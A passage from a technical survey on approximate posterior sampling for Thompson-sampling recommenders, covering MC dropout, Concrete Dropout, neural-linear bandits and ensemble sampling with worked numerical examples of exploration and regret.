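In a draw from the exact posterior, weights that are too high come with others that are too low, so the errors cancel in the sum. Without the correlations, each weight varies separately over nearly its full prior range, and the errors no longer cancel. In this example, with d features, the variance for the familiar user stays above 1 − 1/d however much data the site collects, which is 0.5 for two features and 0.97 for 30. The algorithm therefore keeps exploring items it already has good data on.

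The diagonal of A measures how much data involve each weight, so inverting it gives variances that keep shrinking as data accumulate. This approximation is overconfident about the unfamiliar user, giving a standard deviation of 0.10 when it should be 1.00. The overconfidence did no harm in the experiment, perhaps because exact Thompson sampling often explores more than necessary. A service could still explore too little when a new kind of user arrives.

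Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, also found similar regret with a diagonal inverse. This was an easy test because they generated the features independently of one another, so there were few correlations for the diagonal inverse to omit.

Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation for networks, aims for the same result as dropping correlations from the inverse covariance matrix, but approaches it through gradual training. When Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, it always did worse than the exact diagonal formula, though more training between decisions helped. The amount of training mattered far more than the missing correlations. This is a serious problem for a live service, which cannot train to convergence after every click.

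### How a small error can cause linear regret

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether regret stays sub-linear if the approximation error stays below a small constant in every round. They measured the error with the alpha-divergence, whose order, written h here, is unrelated to LinUCB's alpha:

error = (1 − ∫ π(m)^h q(m)^(1−h) dm) / (h(1 − h))

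Here m is the list of the arms' expected rewards, π is the exact posterior density and q is the approximate one. As h approaches 1, the formula comes to penalise q mainly for giving low density to values of m where π is high, and as h approaches 0, mainly for giving high density to values where π is low.

For any order h, a small constant error does not guarantee sublinear regret, because for every error limit, one of two constructions gives a case with linear regret.

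When h is above 0, the approximation can explore too much. In every round, it moves a little probability from "arm 1 is better" to "arm 2 is better", even after the exact posterior probability that arm 1 is better is close to 1. With h at 1 and an error of 0.01, the algorithm can choose the worse arm in about 1% of rounds forever. If the arms' click-through rates differ by one percentage point, it loses about 100 clicks in a million rounds, so linear regret is not always large.

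When h is below 1, the approximation can leave out the better arm entirely and so explore too little. This example requires a prior under which showing the worse arm reveals nothing about which arm is better. With such a prior and h at 0, the error is ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the wrong ranking. If p is 99%, the error is only 0.01, but the algorithm never shows the better arm and loses 10,000 clicks in a million rounds.

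Phan and colleagues also give a numerical example. Arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.6 and arm 2 has 0.5, but the prior means are 0.1 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One approximation multiplies the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, and another by 0.3. The table shows how often each would choose arm 1, the better arm, before it has any data on that arm.

| Posterior | First round | Once arm 2's reward is known to be 0.5 |
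|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13% | 21% |
| Too wide | 40% | 43% |
| Too narrow | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Over 100 rounds, both approximations had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling. The wide one kept choosing arm 2 after it had enough data to stop, while the narrow one chose it in most rounds. Both would do better in a long enough run, because even a rescaled posterior narrows as data accumulate. The proofs of linear regret use approximations designed to fail.

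Forced exploration fixes the problem when h is 0 or less. The algorithm picks a random arm with a probability that shrinks towards zero but whose sum over all rounds is infinite, such as 1/t in round t. These random picks make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm. If the approximation still gave another arm a fixed probability, its error would eventually exceed any constant limit, however large, so an approximation that stays within such a limit must concentrate too. Forced exploration fails when h is above 0, because the approximation can keep choosing the wrong arm even after the exact posterior has concentrated.

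The simulations are consistent with this. Showing random items at a rate of 1/t lowered the regret of the narrow approximation but not of the wide one. But the guarantee may take too long to be useful for a recommender. A rate of 1/t gives only about 14 random showings in a million rounds, far too few to show each of 1,000 items even once.

Huang and colleagues found a condition that needs no forced exploration and also covers linear models with features. Thompson sampling keeps its d^(3/2) √T regret rate, with larger constant factors, if the alpha-divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors stays below some constant for one order above 1 and one order below 0. The limit for the order above 1 ensures enough exploration, and the other prevents too much. Their proof covers only linear rewards, and a service with a deep network could not normally check the condition because it does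 not have the exact posterior.

### Uncertainty about one item and about several

An approximation can describe the uncertainty about each item correctly and still lead to poor exploration. Suppose an established article has a known click-through rate of 4%, and ten new sports articles each have an estimated rate of 3%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each new article's sampled rate then exceeds 4% in 16% of rounds.

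If the only uncertainty is how much the user likes sport, the draws for all ten new articles should rise and fall together, so a new article appears in 16% of rounds. If the algorithm draws a rate for each article separately, a new article appears in 82% of rounds. The spread for each article is the same in both cases, but separate draws produce about five times as much exploration.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, distinguish marginal predictions, which cover a single outcome, from joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together. In one of their examples, a service recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to like at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types.

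| Film | Chance that type 1 likes it | Chance that type 2 likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Based on the marginal predictions alone, C and D look like the best choices, but there is a 13.5% chance that the user likes neither. Choosing A and B makes it almost certain that the user likes one of them, but only the joint prediction shows this.

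Joint predictions also matter when one item is shown repeatedly, as with the two coins of Cai and colleagues. If K − 1 items behave like the fair coin and one like the coin that always lands on the same side, an algorithm with only marginal predictions needs on the order of K rounds to find the item that differs.

Wen and colleagues proved that good joint predictions are enough for a version of Thompson sampling to do well. If the algorithm predicts m future responses for every arm together, with an average Kullback–Leibler error of at most g relative to the exact posterior, then

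regret ≤ √(KT ln K / 2) + T (K/√(2m) + √(2g))

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The others grow in proportion to T, so the guarantee is useful only if m is large and g is very small. To keep the last term below 0.01 clicks per round, g must be below 0.00005.

Wen and colleagues observe that most tests of uncertainty estimates for neural networks score only marginal predictions. A network can therefore do well on these tests and still be a poor guide to which items a recommender should explore.

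## Monte Carlo dropout as a posterior sampler

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) is one of the easiest approximations to try, because it works with networks that engineers already train with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that applying a random mask to such a network amounts to drawing its weights from an approximate posterior. A recommender could then run Thompson sampling by scoring items under a random mask. Its weakness for cold start is that the spread of the scores may depend more on the network's design than on how often the system has shown an item.

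### From training to decisions

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. For each training example, a random mask keeps each hidden unit with probability k and sets the outputs of the rest to zero. Training then adjusts the weights so that the remaining units predict the reward better. This prevents a unit from depending on particular other units, because those are often dropped.

Most systems switch dropout off after training and multiply each unit's output by k, so that the total stays at its average size. MC dropout leaves it on:

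1. When a visitor arrives, draw a mask.
2. Run each candidate item's features through the masked network, which takes one forward pass per candidate.
3. Show the item with the highest score.
4. Record the reward and add it to the data for the next training run.

Suppose the last hidden layer has four units and k is 0.5. The units add 0.02, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03 to the score of article A, and 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02 to that of article B. Both articles score 0.05 when averaged over all masks. A mask that keeps only the first and third units gives A a score of 0.03 and B a score of 0.07, so the system shows B. A mask that keeps only the second and fourth units swaps the two scores.

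Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on a simulated agent that moves around a small world, collecting some objects and avoiding others. After a warm-up of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an epsilon-greedy agent took 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explain that it was still sampling random moves, whereas the epsilon-greedy agent had stopped exploring by then.

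### One mask for all candidates, or one for each

Thompson sampling draws one model and compares all the items under it, so the candidates in a round should share a dropout mask. The algorithm in *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Collier and Urdiales Llorens, 2018) draws the dropout noise once per round and scores every action with the resulting weights. A network with a separate output for each item shares the mask automatically, because one forward pass produces all the scores.

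A system can easily use separate masks by accident. Standard training draws a new mask for every example, as Gal and Ghahramani describe, so a program that scores 1,000 candidates as one batch with the same code will give each candidate its own mask.

The difference matters most when candidates resemble one another. If article C has the same features as article A, a shared mask always gives them the same score. Separate masks can give them different scores, which causes the same excess exploration as drawing separately for each of the ten new sports articles in the earlier example.

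Different visitors should still get different masks, just as Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each visitor between updates.

### Computing cost

With one mask per round, Thompson sampling needs one pass per candidate, the same as a greedy policy. A UCB algorithm has to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each candidate's score from many masked passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

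Ten passes are still fairly few for a confidence bound. If the scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from ten passes has a typical error of about 24%, compared with 7% for 100 passes. Scoring 1,000 candidates with ten passes each takes 10,000 network evaluations per visitor instead of 1,000. The passes can run in parallel, so the visitor need not wait longer, but they still add to the service's computing bill.

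Confining dropout to the last hidden layer removes most of this computation. The lower layers then produce the same output under every mask, so the system computes it once and repeats only the final step. In the network from the previous section, with 54 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and seven outputs, the lower layers take 15,400 multiplications and the final step takes 700. A hundred full passes take 1.61 million multiplications, while a hundred masks on the last hidden layer take 85,400, about 19 times fewer.

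If the score is a plain weighted sum of the last layer's units, the system doesn't need to sample at all. Let c₁, …, cₘ be the contributions of the m units before dropout. The masked score then has

mean = k (c₁ + … + cₘ) and variance = k(1 − k) (c₁² + … + cₘ²)

One ordinary pass supplies all the contributions and therefore the bonus for a UCB algorithm. For article A above, the formula gives a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.027. Thompson sampling gains little from this shortcut because it needs only one mask anyway.

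Gal and Ghahramani used last-layer dropout in an image classifier, which they describe as the usual practice. They rotated an image of a handwritten "1" by increasing angles and ran each version through the network 100 times with different dropout masks. At some angles the network classified the image as a "5", but the class scores overlapped so much across masks that their spread indicated the classification was unreliable.

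The drawback is that last-layer dropout treats the weights of the lower layers as certain. If those layers give a new kind of item the same internal features as a familiar one, the two items get the same score under any dropout mask applied to both, even though the system has no data on the new one.

### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani justify dropout using variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a candidate distribution q is the average of ln(q/posterior) over weights drawn from q.

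Each distribution q in the approximating family sets a unit's vector of outgoing weights to a fixed vector with probability k and to zero otherwise, independently for each unit. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as applying a dropout mask to a network with those fixed weights. The remaining task is to find the fixed weights that bring q closest to the posterior.

The intractable integral p(data) adds only a constant to the divergence, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to minimising

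−E[ln p(data | w)] + KL(q, prior)

where E averages over weights w drawn from q, and KL(q, prior) is the divergence between q and the prior. The two terms correspond to familiar parts of training:

- **Prediction error.** The first term measures how badly the masked networks predict the data. Drawing one mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and this estimate is the ordinary dropout loss.
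- **Weight penalty.** If the prior on each weight is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/l, the second term is approximately k l²/2 times the sum of the squared fixed weights, plus a constant. This is the usual penalty on large weights, known as weight decay.

For squared-error training on N examples, dividing everything by N and by the noise precision τ (one over the variance of the noise) gives a weight decay of

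lambda = k l² / (2Nτ)

Training a network with dropout and this weight decay therefore carries out the variational optimisation. The trained weights define q, and each forward pass with dropout left on draws a sample from q.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation requires a normal prior, dropout before every layer of weights, and enough hidden units for the approximation to the second term to hold. It also determines how the weight decay, lambda, must change as data arrive. If the training set grows from 10,000 examples to a million, lambda should fall to a hundredth of its earlier value. Leaving it unchanged implicitly narrows the prior or changes the noise estimate.

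The dropout rate, 1 − k, is chosen before training. Training finds the best fixed weights for that rate, but the closest distribution with a rate of 50%, for example, may still match the posterior poorly. The normal prior also contains little information about recommendation. It describes individual weights, whereas the people running a service are more likely to know something about click rates, such as that new sports articles usually get about 3%.

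Gal and Ghahramani tested MC dropout's predictions on ten standard regression datasets. On all ten, it had a better average log-likelihood than two established approximations, a measure that rewards accurate predictions with an appropriate spread. However, they used dropout rates of only 5% or 0.5% and tuned the noise precision separately. On the Boston housing data, removing dropout lowered the log-likelihood only from −2.46 to −2.59, close to the −2.57 of one of the other methods. Much of the score therefore seems to come from the estimate of noise in the outcomes, which should not guide exploration.

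They also trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values well beyond the period of the data. The spread of the masked predictions grew with distance from the data when the networks used ReLU units, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off. MC dropout can thus produce high uncertainty for an item whose features are far from anything in the log. A new article with ordinary features is a harder case, because its inputs resemble those in the log even though nobody has seen the article.

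### Objections to the Bayesian interpretation

The divergence in Gal and Ghahramani's argument is, strictly speaking, undefined. A normal prior and its posterior both give zero probability to all of a unit's outgoing weights being exactly zero, while dropout gives this event a probability of 1 − k. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore has no finite value, whatever the fixed weights are.

Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing each exact value with an extremely narrow normal distribution. As its width shrinks to zero, the divergence becomes infinite, but the part that grows does not depend on the fixed weights, so it does not affect training. They suggest a width of about 10⁻³³, which a computer would in effect treat as zero.

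Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, made this repair rigorous. They proved that the narrow normals and an alternative using a fine grid of values lead to the same objective, which they called the quasi-KL divergence, once a growing constant is subtracted. Unlike a true divergence, it does not have a minimum of zero when the two distributions match, and they left open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. It may also be unreliable for choosing the prior's settings, which they suggested may be why engineers usually have to tune those settings on held-out data.

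One of their examples shows what such an approximation can lose. They used the quasi-KL divergence to fit a normal distribution confined to a few dimensions to a full-dimensional one. The best fit kept the directions with the greatest variance and had no variance in any other. A bandit using that approximation would treat every omitted direction as known.

*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, examines only a variant that multiplies weights by normally distributed noise instead of setting units to zero. The variant's prior on each weight w is proportional to 1/|w|. The area under this curve is the same between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the same again for each further tenfold step towards zero, so the total area near zero is infinite.

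Unless the data rule out a weight of zero, the posterior also has infinite area and is not a probability distribution, so the variant has no proper posterior to approximate. It can still predict well because the training objective cancels some of these problems. The objection does not apply to MC dropout with a normal prior, which has a proper posterior.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* reports that, on test problems with an exact solution, MC dropout's predictive distribution gave zero probability to the true model. It also finds that the distribution's many peaks, which Gal and Ghahramani had expected, come from the design of the method and are absent from the true distribution.

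### A spread that does not shrink

A small example shows what this means for exploration. Suppose an item has a click rate of 5%, and a network predicts it by adding up the outputs of 100 equal units, each kept with probability 0.5. Let r be the observed click rate, m the number of units and c the contribution of each. Apart from the randomness of the clicks, which training cannot change, the expected squared error under dropout is

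(r − mkc)² + mk(1 − k)c²

The first part is the squared error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance that the masks add. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = r/(1 + k(m − 1)). When r = 0.05, c = 0.00099, so the masked predictions have a mean of 0.0495 and a standard deviation of 0.00495.

The formula does not include the number of showings, so dropout's spread is about 0.005 for both a new item with 10 showings and an old one with a million. The true standard error of a 5% click rate is about 0.069 for the new item and 0.0002 for the old one. Dropout's spread is therefore about 14 times too narrow for the new item and 23 times too wide for the old one, and it matches the standard error only at around 1,900 showings.

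In general, the spread divided by the mean is √((1 − k)/(km)), which is 10% here. With 25 units it would be 20%, and with 400 units 5%. An engineer who widens the network to improve its predictions would therefore also reduce exploration, even with the same data.

Because the spread is proportional to the prediction, an unlucky start is especially harmful. An item with a true click rate of 5% has a 60% chance of getting no clicks in its first 10 showings. Every contribution is then zero, so every mask predicts a click rate of zero. If the item is competing with an established item whose click rate is 4%, it will practically never be shown again, just as under a greedy policy. With one click in those 10 showings, its estimate would have been about 10% with a spread of 0.01, and it would have been shown in almost every round.

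With long records, dropout has the opposite problem and keeps exploring after the click rates are known. Suppose two items have known click rates of 5% and 4%, and the system draws a separate mask for each. It will show the worse item in about 6% of rounds, however much data it has, and lose about 590 clicks per million rounds. With a shared mask, it never shows the worse item, because every unit contributes more to the better one. But a shared mask would also prevent exploration if those rates were rough estimates from ten showings each.

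Real networks have unequal units, bias terms and nonlinear outputs, so they do not follow these figures exactly. A shared mask usually leaves some exploration, as it did for articles A and B, where different units favoured different articles. The amount of exploration depends on how the network divides its prediction among units, and that division does not measure how much evidence the network has seen.

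### Osband's objection

Ian Osband first raised this objection in 2016. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) restate it in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and correct an error in the original derivation. They write that "the dropout rate does not depend on the data", and prove that if training minimises the average loss plus a fixed weight penalty, copying every example in the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. MC dropout trained this way therefore gives the same distribution for one click in 10 showings as for 100,000 clicks in a million.

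This proof does not fully apply to Gal and Ghahramani's formula, because the formula's weight penalty shrinks as the dataset grows. In the 100-unit example, however, the penalty reduces the mean and the spread by the same factor, so the spread stays at 10% of the mean. The penalty is also strongest when data are scarce, so it narrows the spread for a new item when the spread should be wider.

Osband and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling with fixed-rate dropout has linear regret in a simple problem with two arms, where one pays out half the time and the other slightly more often. Whatever the dropout rate, the number of units or the penalty, the mask has some chance of removing every unit behind the better arm's score, so the algorithm keeps choosing the worse arm some of the time.

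The loss that this proof guarantees can be tiny. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 50%, the chance of removing all of them is below one in 10³⁰. Osband and colleagues call the bound very conservative, and ordinary masks cause far more loss than those that remove every unit. If two arms give a reward 50% and 51% of the time and each gets its own mask, the 100-unit model picks the worse arm in about 44% of rounds, even with unlimited data. Over a million rounds, it loses about 4,400 units of reward.

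Osband and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The spread from dropout did not narrow as they added data, whereas the spread from networks trained on resampled data did. They also tested dropout on tasks that require a long sequence of correct actions before any reward appears. Dropout did not scale to the larger tasks, even after they tuned the dropout rate and how often they redrew the mask. Those tasks are much harder to explore than a recommender's single choice, so this result is weaker evidence about bandits than the two-arm example.

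### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders of dropout accept the point about fixed dropout rates. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, explain that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it cannot shrink to zero and still fit the data. They argue that the rate must be part of the approximation and fall towards zero as data accumulate.

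Engineers can choose the rate by training several networks and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. This is expensive for large models and impractical for a bandit, which would need a new search every time its data grew. Concrete Dropout instead learns a rate for each layer during training. It adds a term to the objective that rewards randomness in the masks:

average prediction loss + (1/N) × (weight penalty − m H(rate))

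Here m is the number of units that dropout can remove, and H is the entropy of the mask for one unit, which is highest at a dropout rate of 50%. With little data, the entropy term pushes the rate towards 50%. As N grows, this term has less effect and the prediction loss pushes the rate lower.

An ordinary mask contains only zeros and ones, so a small change in the rate does not change a given mask smoothly, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Gal and colleagues replace each zero or one with

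z = sigmoid( (ln(rate/(1 − rate)) + ln(u/(1 − u))) / t )

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant called the temperature. A value of z near 1 means that the unit is dropped. With a rate of 20% and t at 0.1, z is almost exactly 1 for u = 0.9 and almost exactly 0 for u = 0.5. It takes intermediate values only when u is close to 0.8. The masks therefore remain nearly binary, but z now changes smoothly with the rate.

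In a test on data simulated from a straight line plus noise, the learned dropout rates started near 50% with 10 data points and fell to between 20% and 40% with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. This contradicts the claim that dropout cannot respond to the amount of data, but it does not show that it responds by the right amount. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on how fast it improves or how far it remains from the exact posterior.

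The 100-unit example illustrates the possible gap. The table shows the dropout rate that minimises Gal and colleagues' objective when the observed click rate is 5%, the noise variance equals the variance of clicks at that rate, and the weight penalty is negligible.

| Showings | True standard error | Learned dropout rate | Dropout spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 50% | 0.0050 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 48% | 0.0047 |
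| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 35% | 0.0037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 5% | 0.0012 |

Learning the dropout rate reduces the excess exploration of old items, although the spread is still about five times too wide after a million showings. It does not help the new item, because the entropy term never pushes the rate above 50%, and even at 50% the spread is only 0.005.

Sharing a network among items could make cold start worse because Concrete Dropout learns one dropout rate per layer, not one per item. Suppose a layer has learned a dropout rate of 5% from a million showings of established items, and a new item's prediction uses the same 100 units equally. After 10 showings at a click rate of 5%, the new item gets a spread of 0.0012, about 60 times narrower than its true standard error of 0.069. With the fixed dropout rate of 50%, the spread is 14 times too narrow. The shared data justify some confidence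 because they show how similar items usually perform, but they contain little information about what makes this item more or less popular than its features suggest.

### Learned rates in bandit experiments

Collier and Urdiales Llorens applied Concrete Dropout to Thompson sampling at HubSpot, a marketing software company, where one problem was choosing what time of day to send an email so that the recipient would open it, click on it or reply. They tested the method on two simulated tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They retrained the network after 128 examples, then 256, 512 and so on, because retraining after every response would be impractical for a live service.

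The Mushroom task uses a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with up to 22 features each. In each round, the algorithm receives the features of one mushroom and selects either "eat" or "decline". Eating an edible mushroom earns 1, eating a poisonous one earns 0, and declining earns 1 with probability 0.5. The best policy is to eat every edible mushroom and decline every poisonous one.

The Casino Parity task has 32 slot machines, each identified by a binary string. Machines whose string contains an even number of ones pay out 70% of the time, and the others pay out 30%. The algorithm sees one machine's string and can play either that machine or one chosen at random. Changing any single digit reverses the correct decision, so a linear model of the digits cannot learn the rule.

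| Method | Regret, Mushroom | Regret, Casino Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout with a learned rate | 252 | 1,258 |
| Dropout with a fixed rate | 658 | 1,536 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon at 5% | 1,718 | 2,718 |
| Thompson sampling without features | 24,048 | 25,102 |

Learning the dropout rate instead of fixing it reduced regret by 62% on the Mushroom task and by 18% on Casino Parity. It also ended exploration earlier on the Mushroom task, as a falling dropout rate should. The much larger gap between the last row and the others comes from the features, not the exploration method.

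The comparison with epsilon-greedy is less informative, because epsilon stays fixed at 5%. A better fixed dropout rate might also have narrowed the gap. Collier and Urdiales Llorens report one regret figure per method and not how much it varied between runs, so the 18% difference deserves more caution than the 62% one.

Neither task resembles item cold start. Each has the same two choices throughout, and the algorithm begins with 128 random decisions, which give it data on both. The experiments therefore show the benefit of exploring less as data accumulate, but they do not test whether dropout explores an item enough when it arrives late and competes with established ones.

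Gupta, Tavker and colleagues (2026) write in *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* that uncertainty estimates in neural bandits, often based on dropout or linear approximations, are highly sensitive to their settings and can be brittle during cold start. Their experiments on eight datasets include several neural bandits, but none of these bandits uses dropout, so the experiments do not test the claim for dropout.

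## Other ways to sample from an approximate posterior

The spread of dropout's predictions hardly depends on how much data the system has. Other methods make the spread depend on the data by storing more, such as a matrix like LinUCB's A, several networks or a spread for every weight. They differ in how they draw a sample, how they learn from a new response and how much computing each step takes. Examples that depend on a network's size use the 16,307-parameter network from earlier sections, which has two hidden layers of 100 units.

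### The neural-linear method

A neural-linear bandit trains a network to predict rewards, then runs linear Thompson sampling on the outputs of the last hidden layer. Riquelme and colleagues store the network, a log of past rounds and, for each arm, the statistics A and b. They compute these statistics from the vector z of hidden-unit outputs instead of the raw features x. Each round has four steps:

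1. Run the context through the network to get z.
2. For each arm, draw a noise variance s², then draw weights from N(A⁻¹b, s²A⁻¹).
3. Show the arm whose weights give the highest predicted reward for z.
4. For that arm, add zz' to A and r times z to b.

These decisions don't use the network's own output layer. Retraining the network is a separate, less frequent step, which Riquelme and colleagues did every 20 rounds.

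The drawn variance s² replaces the hand-tuned v². It comes from an inverse gamma distribution, whose mean is scale/(shape − 1). After n showings, the shape has grown by n/2 and the scale by half of (sum of squared rewards − b'A⁻¹b). If the shape and scale both start at 6 and the only feature is a constant 1, the mean variance is 1.2 before any data arrive. After 1,000 showings with a click-through rate of 5%, it is 0.059, close to the true variance of a click, 0.0475. Exploration therefore starts strong and weakens as the estimate of the reward noise improves.

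The extra memory and computation are modest for a few arms. With 100 hidden units and seven arms, the matrices hold 70,000 numbers, compared with 266 million for a covariance matrix over the whole network. Scoring the arms takes about 70,000 multiplications on top of the 15,400 for the hidden layers.

A separate matrix per item is impractical for a large catalogue. The alternative is to give the network the item's features as inputs and keep one shared matrix. NeuralLinUCB does this with a UCB bonus, as Zhu and Van Roy (2023) explain in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*. A new article with its own matrix starts with high uncertainty, but with a shared matrix it starts with low uncertainty if its hidden features are similar to those of established articles, even if nobody has seen it.

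### When retraining moves the features

A and b describe the old hidden features, so they can become misleading when the network changes. Suppose the first hidden unit responds to sports readers and the second to evening visitors. If the site has shown an article to 100 sports readers, all in the daytime, A has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. With v at 1, the standard deviation of the predicted reward is 0.10 for daytime sports readers and 1 for evening visitors who don't read sports. If retraining swaps the two units, the network makes the same predictions, but the old A gives daytime sports readers a standard deviation of 1 and evening visitors who don't read sports 0.10.

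Riquelme and colleagues avoid this by running the whole log through the network after each retraining and rebuilding A and b. For a million logged rounds, that takes a million forward passes and about 10 billion multiplications to form the zz' terms. They acknowledge that this may require too much computation in practice.

Keeping only recent rounds is cheaper, but the system then forgets what it learned from the deleted ones. Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, proposed the first neural-linear method designed to withstand this forgetting with limited memory. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, developed a version that updates at every step. It looks for a new covariance matrix C that leaves the uncertainty about each stored round unchanged:

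z_new' C z_new = z_old' A_old⁻¹ z_old

The algorithm starts with C equal to A_old⁻¹ and adjusts it by gradient descent, correcting the result after each step so that no variance is negative. The network's current output weights become the new prior mean. Since A_old reflects rounds that are no longer stored, C preserves some information from them.

The method can still fail for unfamiliar users. In the swap example, every stored round involves a daytime sports reader, so the equation corrects only the second diagonal entry of C. The first keeps its old value of 1/101, and the evening visitors' standard deviation stays at 0.10 when it should be 1. Features usually drift gradually instead of swapping, which makes the errors smaller, but the stored rounds contain little information about kinds of user the system has rarely encountered. The method also assumes that rewards are nearly linear in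 every set of features the network produces during training. Nabati and colleagues concede that this assumption may be too strong.

### Ensembles and the bootstrap

An ensemble stores J models, picks one at random in each round and uses it to score all the candidates. Choosing an item therefore costs no more than with a single network, while training costs J times as much. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, make the models disagree by the right amount as follows:

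1. Draw each model's starting weights from the prior.
2. After each round, give every model the observed reward plus its own random noise.
3. Train each model to fit its noisy rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting weights.

For a single item without features, a model's estimate is the sum of its prior draw and its n noisy rewards, divided by n + 1. If the prior draw and each noise term have variance v², the estimates have variance v²/(n + 1) across models, which equals the posterior variance. Lu and Van Roy prove that linear models with features are also exact posterior draws if the sequence of items is fixed in advance. In a bandit, the choice of items depends on the models, so the draws are only approximate.

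The bootstrap trains each model on a different subset of the data, without changing the rewards. In Riquelme and colleagues' version, each new round enters each model's dataset with a fixed probability, such as 80%. Even at 100%, the models differ because their initial weights and the order of their training data are random.

This variation can disappear when clicks are rare. If a new item has had 10 showings and no clicks, every subset of those showings also has no clicks. All the models may then learn to predict zero, and the system stops showing the item.

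### Fixed random prior functions

Osband and colleagues address this by adding a second network to each model. This network, the prior function, has random weights that never change:

prediction = trained network(x) + prior function(x)

Training adjusts the first network so that the sum fits the data. The trained network cancels the prior function where data are plentiful, but much of the prior function remains where data are scarce, so the models' predictions differ there.

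In the single-item linear case with unaltered rewards, a model whose prior function outputs p predicts a click-through rate of (clicks + p)/(n + 1) after n showings. After 10 showings without a click, a model with p = 0.8 predicts 0.073 and one with p = −0.8 predicts −0.073. If an established item has a click-through rate of 4%, only the first model still shows the new item. After 100 showings without a click, the first model predicts 0.008 and switches to the established item.

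With noisy rewards and a linear model, prior functions also produce exact posterior draws. So does the simpler method of penalising distance from random starting weights, but Osband and colleagues found that prior functions worked significantly better in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that this is because a deep network's starting weights also affect how well it trains, which makes them poorly suited to serve as the prior, and because it is easier to express a prior belief about a few outputs than about thousands of weights.

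The argument is less secure for deep networks because the trained network also generalises. If it learns to cancel the prior function for familiar items, it may also do so for similar new ones.

### How many models an ensemble needs

A small ensemble can miss an item altogether. Suppose exact Thompson sampling would show a new item in 3% of rounds. If each of ten models independently has a 3% chance of ranking the item first, there is a 74% chance that none does. With 100 models, the chance is 5%. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each visitor, but an ensemble keeps the same models until new data change them.

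*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) notes that smaller ensembles act more greedily, which can help over short periods but can also lead them to settle too early on a poor choice. In its simulated problem with a small network, 30 models were enough. Jeon and colleagues say ensembles usually need around 100 models, which they consider infeasible for a network the size of Facebook's.

Justifying small ensembles theoretically took several years, even for linear models. Lu and Van Roy's regret bound required a number of models that grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, but Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, report a flaw in its proof. Their own bound requires more models than there are rounds, so it doesn't justify small ensembles. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced the requirement to about d log T models, with a regret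 bound of order (d log T)^(5/2) √T. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) kept that ensemble size and lowered the bound to d^(3/2) √T, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the bound for Thompson sampling.

According to the same analysis, adding noise takes no extra computing but adding models does, so it is better to keep the ensemble small and make the noise larger. The analysis also covers scoring items with every model and taking the highest score, as in a UCB algorithm. This takes J times as much computing per decision and raises the effective bonus by a factor of √(log J) at best.

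Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduced the number of models to about d log d + d log log T. Their algorithm gives every model fresh noise, scaled to the current A, whenever A has more than doubled in some direction, which happens only about d log T times. With 100 features, squaring the number of rounds doubles the earlier requirement but adds only about 69 models to the new one, ignoring constant factors. The number cannot fall much further, because an ensemble of d/2 models or fewer can have linear regret. The refresh relies on A describing the uncertainty correctly, so the guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

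### One network with many random directions

*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the separate models of an ordinary ensemble with one estimate and J vectors that represent directions of uncertainty. To draw a model, Ensemble++ multiplies each vector by a separate random number and adds the results to the estimate. With ten vectors, it can therefore draw any number of different models, not just the ten in an ordinary ensemble of that size.

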